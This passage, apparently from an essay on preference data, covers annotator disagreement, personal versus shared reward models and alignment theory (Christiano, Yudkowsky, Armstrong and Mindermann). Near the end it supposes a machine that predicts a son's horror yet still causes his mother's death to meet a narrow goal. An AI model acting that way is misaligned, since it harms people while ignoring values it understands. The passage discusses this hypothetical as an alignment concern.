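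Demographic groups can differ widely over particular harms even when group membership explains only a small share of the variance. In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. Race explains only about 11% of the variance in these 48 judgements, but the two groups' majorities disagree. Predicting each group's majority judgement would be right for 67% of the annotators, compared with 52% if "unsafe" were predicted for everyone.

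Pooling the judgements can therefore hide a minority's view. If nine in ten annotators were White and one in ten Black, only about 39% would call the reply unsafe, and a developer who followed the majority would treat it as safe. A personal model could avoid this, but it would need data on each user, while a developer could recruit more Black annotators before launch. One conversation doesn't prove a general pattern, since chance alone would produce a gap this large in about seven of the 350 conversations, but the history of racist violence in the US is a clear reason to expect a gap in this conversation.

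Analyzing one attribute at a time can also miss differences. Homan and colleagues found no clear overall effect of gender or of most ethnic categories, but did find effects of combinations. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White annotators to report a possible safety problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. These opposite effects partly cancel out when all women are compared with all men. HUMAINE's published model adds up the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't detect effects of combinations either.

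The groups that best explain disagreement may not be the ones researchers record. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their shared view of which responses were safer explained only about 27% of the variance in ratings. On professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, they agreed less than chance would predict. The study attributes this to different clinical frameworks. With only three experts, it can't separate the effect of a framework from the effect of the individual, but differences in clinical training could plausibly lead colleagues of the same age and ethnicity to disagree.

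Recording more attributes and combining them makes the groups smaller, and as Orlikowski and colleagues found, a detailed enough profile identifies one person. The estimate for East Asian women already depends on few people, because the dataset has only 24 annotators in its Asian category, which excludes South Asians, and some of them are men.

### How many annotators an evaluation needs

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people should judge each item. The researchers repeatedly drew annotators and conversations at random from DICES and simulated two AI models. One answered like the annotators, and the other did the same but with 30% of its answers randomly altered. A reliable evaluation should show that the second model is worse.

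The answer depends on whether the simulation keeps the same annotators for every conversation, as in the real data. If it does, a harsh annotator affects all the results, and judging more conversations doesn't average out her harshness. Suppose the variance in annotators' levels is 10, and each of 100 conversations gets ten ratings. If the same ten people rate every conversation, their levels add 10/10 = 1 to the variance of the overall average. If a different ten people rate each conversation, they add only 10/1,000 = 0.01. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating therefore makes an evaluation look more certain than it is.

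For one measure, the average gap between the models' and the annotators' distributions of answers, 1,000 ratings were enough whether or not the simulation kept the same people throughout. But keeping the same people raised the best number of annotators per conversation from 40 to 100, compared with the three to five that evaluations typically use. Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100, so the best number could be higher still.

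They leave demographic groups to future work, but judging by the numbers, small groups are hard to measure. If each of DICES's 12 combinations of age and ethnicity needed 40 annotators, the dataset would need 480. The 350-conversation part has 104, or about nine per combination. Comparing two groups differs from comparing two models, so 480 is only a rough guide. Still, nine people are too few to distinguish a moderate group difference from the individual habits of whoever happened to take part.

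## What the proportions say about personal and shared models

If 40% of the disagreement between people is individual, a personal model might seem to do 40% of the work of serving them. This inference fails even in the simplest case. In the earlier example, item variance was 40, rater-by-item variance 20 and error variance 30. Only the last two terms make people disagree, so individual taste makes up 20/50 = 40% of what divides them. Under the normal model used earlier, perfect information about one or both of the stable parts would predict a user's choices between two responses this often:

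| Information the model has | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only her own taste | 66% |
| Only the shared component | 73% |
| Both | 80% |

Information about her taste adds 16 points if the model has nothing else, but only 7 if it already has the shared component. Taste therefore accounts for about half of the 30-point improvement over guessing if it is added first, and about a quarter if it is added second.

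### What everyone agrees on

The table also applies only once somebody has found two responses worth comparing. Suppose there are 10,000 possible responses to the PostgreSQL prompt, and only two of them, the terminal and the description, are sensible. Every annotator would reject the other 9,998, which include a soup recipe and the letter q repeated 500 times. Half of the annotators always want the terminal, and the other half always want the description.

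A preference dataset would normally contain only the two sensible responses, because chatbots rarely write the others. A researcher would find that people split evenly and never change their minds, and would conclude that their preferences are entirely individual. But a system that had to choose from all 10,000 responses would depend heavily on what people share:

| Information the system has | Chance of picking what this user wants |
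|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Which of the two sensible responses she prefers | 1 in 9,999 |
| Which responses everyone rejects | 1 in 2 |
| Both | Certain |

Shared information improves the odds 5,000-fold, and personal information then doubles them. Personal information is almost useless without the shared information. Anyone could raise the factor of 5,000 by adding more nonsense to the list, so it doesn't measure a fact about people.

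Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made the same kind of argument about genes. Geneticists divide the variation in a trait such as height into parts due to genes, environment, their interaction, and error, much as the earlier equation divides ratings. The genetic share is the trait's heritability. It doesn't measure how much genes matter to the trait, though people often read it that way. *Who knows heritability and what do they know*, a 2011 blog post, gives the example of fingers. Genes specify how many fingers humans have, but the number hardly varies, so there is almost no variation to explain.

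According to Lewontin, a trait's genetic variance can be small because genes have little effect on it, or because everyone has the same version of the genes that matter. The analysis of variance can't distinguish these cases. It can miss shared preferences for the same reason. Nearly all users want an answer in the language they wrote in, but if every candidate response is in that language, this preference adds nothing to the item variance.

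Lewontin also calls the analysis local, because its results depend on which genes and environments are common in the population studied. Holding one source of variation fixed can increase the total variance. Suppose a devout annotator and a secular one rate replies that offer religious consolation. When the user's team has lost a football match, both give the reply 50. When the user's father has died, the devout annotator gives it 90 and the secular one 10. The variance of the four ratings is 800. If the researcher drops the football prompt, so that prompts no longer vary, the variance rises to 1,600.

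He allows an exception when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The mix of environments then doesn't matter, and the analysis can describe how genes work. Annotators would meet this condition if one person's ratings were always the same number of points above another's. They would then differ only in harshness, and a personal model would add nothing. So whenever a personal model is useful, the proportions depend on the prompts and responses in the study.

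Lewontin concludes that simple analysis of variance has no use in human genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, a commentary on the article's reprint, Freese (2006) agrees that several of Lewontin's points are correct and still under-appreciated. But Lewontin's conclusion is too strong for preference data. He wanted geneticists to study norms of reaction, which record the trait each genotype produces in each environment. This is impossible for complex human traits because nobody can test one genotype in many environments, but an annotator can judge hundreds of prompts with different sets of responses.

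Developers also have good reason to use the proportions. Current chatbots already avoid nearly all absurd responses, so a developer trying to improve one often has to choose between plausible responses, such as the terminal and the description. The variance among plausible responses helps estimate how much a personal model would add to an otherwise competent chatbot, but it doesn't measure how much of the chatbot's competence came from shared judgements.

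### Why counting parameters doesn't help

Lewontin gives an example that applies directly to personal reward models. When two men build a wall and both of them lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to compare their contributions. When one man only prepares mortar for a partner who does all the laying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense.

A reward model that multiplies shared features by personal weights resembles the second pair of men. In the earlier example, a user's extra weight on brevity favoured response A only because A scored higher than B on brevity, a shared feature. If the two responses had scored the same, her extra weight would have made no difference.

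Counting the numbers in the model might seem to avoid this problem. In the model that Eldagla and colleagues tested, eight features of 4,096 numbers each make 32,768 numbers that all users share, along with eight shared weights. Each user has only eight numbers of her own. But the personal share depends on how many users the model serves:

| Users | Personal numbers | Personal share of the total |
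|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 200 | 1,600 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 99.6% |

If the count included the roughly 8 billion parameters of the network that produces the embeddings, the last figure would fall to about 0.1%. The count also depends on how the developer stores the model. The developer could multiply the shared features by each user's weights and store the resulting 4,096 numbers per user instead of the shared features. The model would make exactly the same predictions, but everything after the embedding would count as personal.

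The small number of personal weights is a design choice, not a finding about people. Barreto and colleagues want shared parameters to far outnumber personal ones so that a new user has to make only a few choices. This also lets a company train the shared part centrally and learn each user's weights locally. In their tests, models that had to fit a small network for each new user did poorly, probably because ten choices were too few to fit so many parameters.

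A few personal weights can also have a large effect. In one of Eldagla and colleagues' tests with artificial users, each model had a single feature. LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, predicted 51% of choices, while their own model, which does, predicted 89%. Most of that difference came from one weight per user, which could reverse every prediction for that user. This helped so much because many of the artificial users had roughly opposite tastes. Among real users, as described earlier, personal weights brought no reliable improvement.

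Barreto and colleagues' model learned its features from about 60,000 examples and could then adapt to a new simulated user from 30 choices, instead of the thousands usually needed for a separate reward model. The difference is a reasonable measure of how much effort the shared features save each user, at least when users are as consistent as simulated ones.

The amount of data a user supplies doesn't measure how much a personal model helps. A user might supply 30 choices and get the same answers as before, or supply one fact that changes the answer completely. To measure the benefit, a researcher has to compare the personal model with a shared one after 5, 10 or 50 judgements from each user, as Eldagla and colleagues did. A model's size is also a poor guide to its benefit. In tests of personalised reward models, Ma and colleagues found that architecture and efficient use of data mattered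 more than scale, and that adding a user's profile helped some underlying models more than others.

### Rare differences that matter a great deal

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a shared model gets 301 of 1,000 requests wrong. In 300 of these cases, the user would have liked the other response slightly better, which counts as 1 unit of harm. In the remaining case, a user with a severe nut allergy asks for a quick dinner and gets a recipe with cashews, which counts as 1,000 units. A personal model that prevented only this mistake would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points but reduce total harm by 77%.

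The allergy is part of the individual component because it affects the same person's choices repeatedly. It would barely affect a variance calculation, since few people have it and few requests involve food. The earlier calculation of the advantage of knowing the user before choosing a response has the same limitation, because it counts how many people get what they prefer but doesn't measure how much they care.

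Averages can also hide differences in how much people benefit from personalisation. Volunteers in the trial by Shenfeld and colleagues preferred the personalised response 67% of the time on average, but some preferred it almost every time while others were nearly indifferent. With only 15 choices each, chance could easily make some volunteers look indifferent. Chance is less likely to explain the volunteers who almost always preferred the personalised response, because someone whose true preference rate was 67% would pick it at least 14 times out of 15 only about 2% of the time.

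High stakes don't generally favour personal models, though. Most of the worst answers a chatbot could give, such as telling someone to mix bleach with ammonia, would be bad for everyone. A shared model can learn to avoid them from anybody's judgements.

### Asking instead of predicting

A chatbot doesn't need a profile of the user with the allergy if it can ask about allergies before suggesting a recipe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses when an assistant should ask in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He argues that the decision should depend on how important the choice is to the user, how confident the assistant is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. A simple version of this rule is to ask if:

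chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a clarifying question annoys the user enough to count as 1 unit of harm. If 1% of people who ask for a recipe have an allergy that would make a mistake do 1,000 units of harm, guessing does 10 units of harm on average, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant has a 30% chance of misreading the PostgreSQL prompt and the mistake would do 2 units of harm, guessing does 0.6 units on average, so it should guess.

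Under the rule, a personal model is worth at most the burden of asking, however harmful a wrong answer would be. A perfect model would save 1 unit on the recipe, by making the question unnecessary, and 0.6 on the PostgreSQL prompt. This limit assumes that the user answers accurately and that the assistant realises it should ask.

To realise this, the assistant has to know that some people have dangerous allergies and that these matter for recipes. This knowledge is shared, in that the assistant can learn it from other people. Christiano accepts that an assistant could get this wrong, for example by failing to ask a useful question because it doesn't understand when it may interrupt.

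Users can't always say what they want when asked. Barreto and colleagues learn people's tastes from their choices because people often can't fully explain why they prefer one behaviour to another. A user may not know how formal she likes an email to be until she sees a draft. Others may misunderstand the question, or may not think to mention that they use a word unusually. Asking therefore works best for facts and for requests with a few clear readings, while a personal model is more useful for tastes that are hard to describe and come up too often to ask about each time.

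### Whether serving one person requires shared values

Christiano's rule for asking follows from his definition of alignment. He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he called this property intent alignment. In his example, an AI goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Learning everything about the operator would make it a better assistant but not more aligned.

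By this definition, a chatbot that prints a terminal for someone who wanted a description has made the same kind of mistake as the AI that bought apples. Most of the disagreements in the earlier sections would then affect how competent an assistant is, not whether it is aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. He considers "what the operator wants" even more problematic than "trying", and sees clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

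Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. It doesn't occur to him to forbid these outcomes in advance, because no human rescuer would consider them.

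Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whoever grants it shares the values that led the person to make it. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," he writes. His argument resembles the example with 10,000 responses, because the device mostly needs to be able to rule out outcomes that everyone would reject. He also raises questions that people would answer differently, such as whether to save the mother if a murderer would die as a result. A complete model of the son's values would have to include his answers to those questions, but most of it would be the same as a model of anyone else's values.

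A machine could know these values without being guided by them. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that his point concerns the complexity of what developers would have to get a superintelligent machine to pursue, and that he never meant such a machine would be unable to understand or predict human values. If its goal were only to increase the distance, the machine might correctly predict that the son would be horrified by the explosion and still cause it.

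Christiano also separates motives from knowledge, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They seem to differ over what the motive must contain. Christiano's AI must aim to do what its operator wants, and it can learn what she wants as it learns other facts. It has to know that she doesn't want her mother blown up, but it doesn't have to care about this independently of her wishes. In Yudkowsky's essay, the granter must share the values themselves. But once it does, the user can ask it to do what he should wish for, which sounds much like Christiano's aim. The main disagreement may therefore be over whether developers can give a machine that aim without first building in much of what people value.

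### What choices reveal about wants

An AI that tries to do what its operator wants still has to work out what that is, and her choices alone can't tell it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function scores how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner turns those scores into behaviour, including any biases or mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour:

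behaviour = planner(reward function)

Suppose a user always chooses the terminal. She may want the terminal and choose what she wants. She may want the description but always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and choose the terminal out of habit. All three explanations fit her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so observing her in more situations wouldn't show which explanation is right.

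Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The explanation that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does is about as simple as an explanation can be. Another explanation reverses both the reward function and the planner in the true one. It is about as complex as the true explanation but gets every preference backwards.

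An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. They also cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person, so the assumptions may also be partly individual. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to infer a good deal from behaviour once some assumptions are in place, and the proof does not rule this out.

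The Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models is already built on the assumption that people are more likely to choose the response they like better. Without that assumption, a model with all its scores reversed would fit the data just as well.

Dividing disagreement into taste and inconsistency also assumes that whatever recurs is taste. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer response because it looks more thorough, but is always disappointed when she has to use it. In a retest, her habit would count as part of the individual component, and a personal model would keep giving her long answers. Repeating the question separates stable from unstable behaviour, which isn't quite the same as separating what she wants from her mistakes.

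### What each side should expect from the measurements

Neither Christiano's position nor Yudkowsky's predicts a particular split between shared and individual preferences. Christiano should expect an assistant with a good shared model to make more mistakes like buying apples when the individual component is larger, and to have more reason to ask questions or learn about its users. The size of the individual component would not show whether an assistant was trying to do what its operator wanted.

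Yudkowsky should expect preference data to understate how much people agree, because annotators almost never see a candidate response as bad as the explosion. A finding that most disagreement is individual wouldn't count against his argument, since people can disagree about many ordinary answers and still agree about nearly everything that would make a wish go wrong. He should also expect capable models to become good at predicting human judgements, so he wouldn't take a high score at this as evidence of safety.

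Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the same choices can support different conclusions about what people want. Two researchers can agree on every variance in the study and still disagree about which answer would serve the annotator, if one treats the preference for long answers as a taste and the other treats it as a bias. Asking her after she has used both answers would help only if the researchers also assume her later judgement is closer to what she wants.
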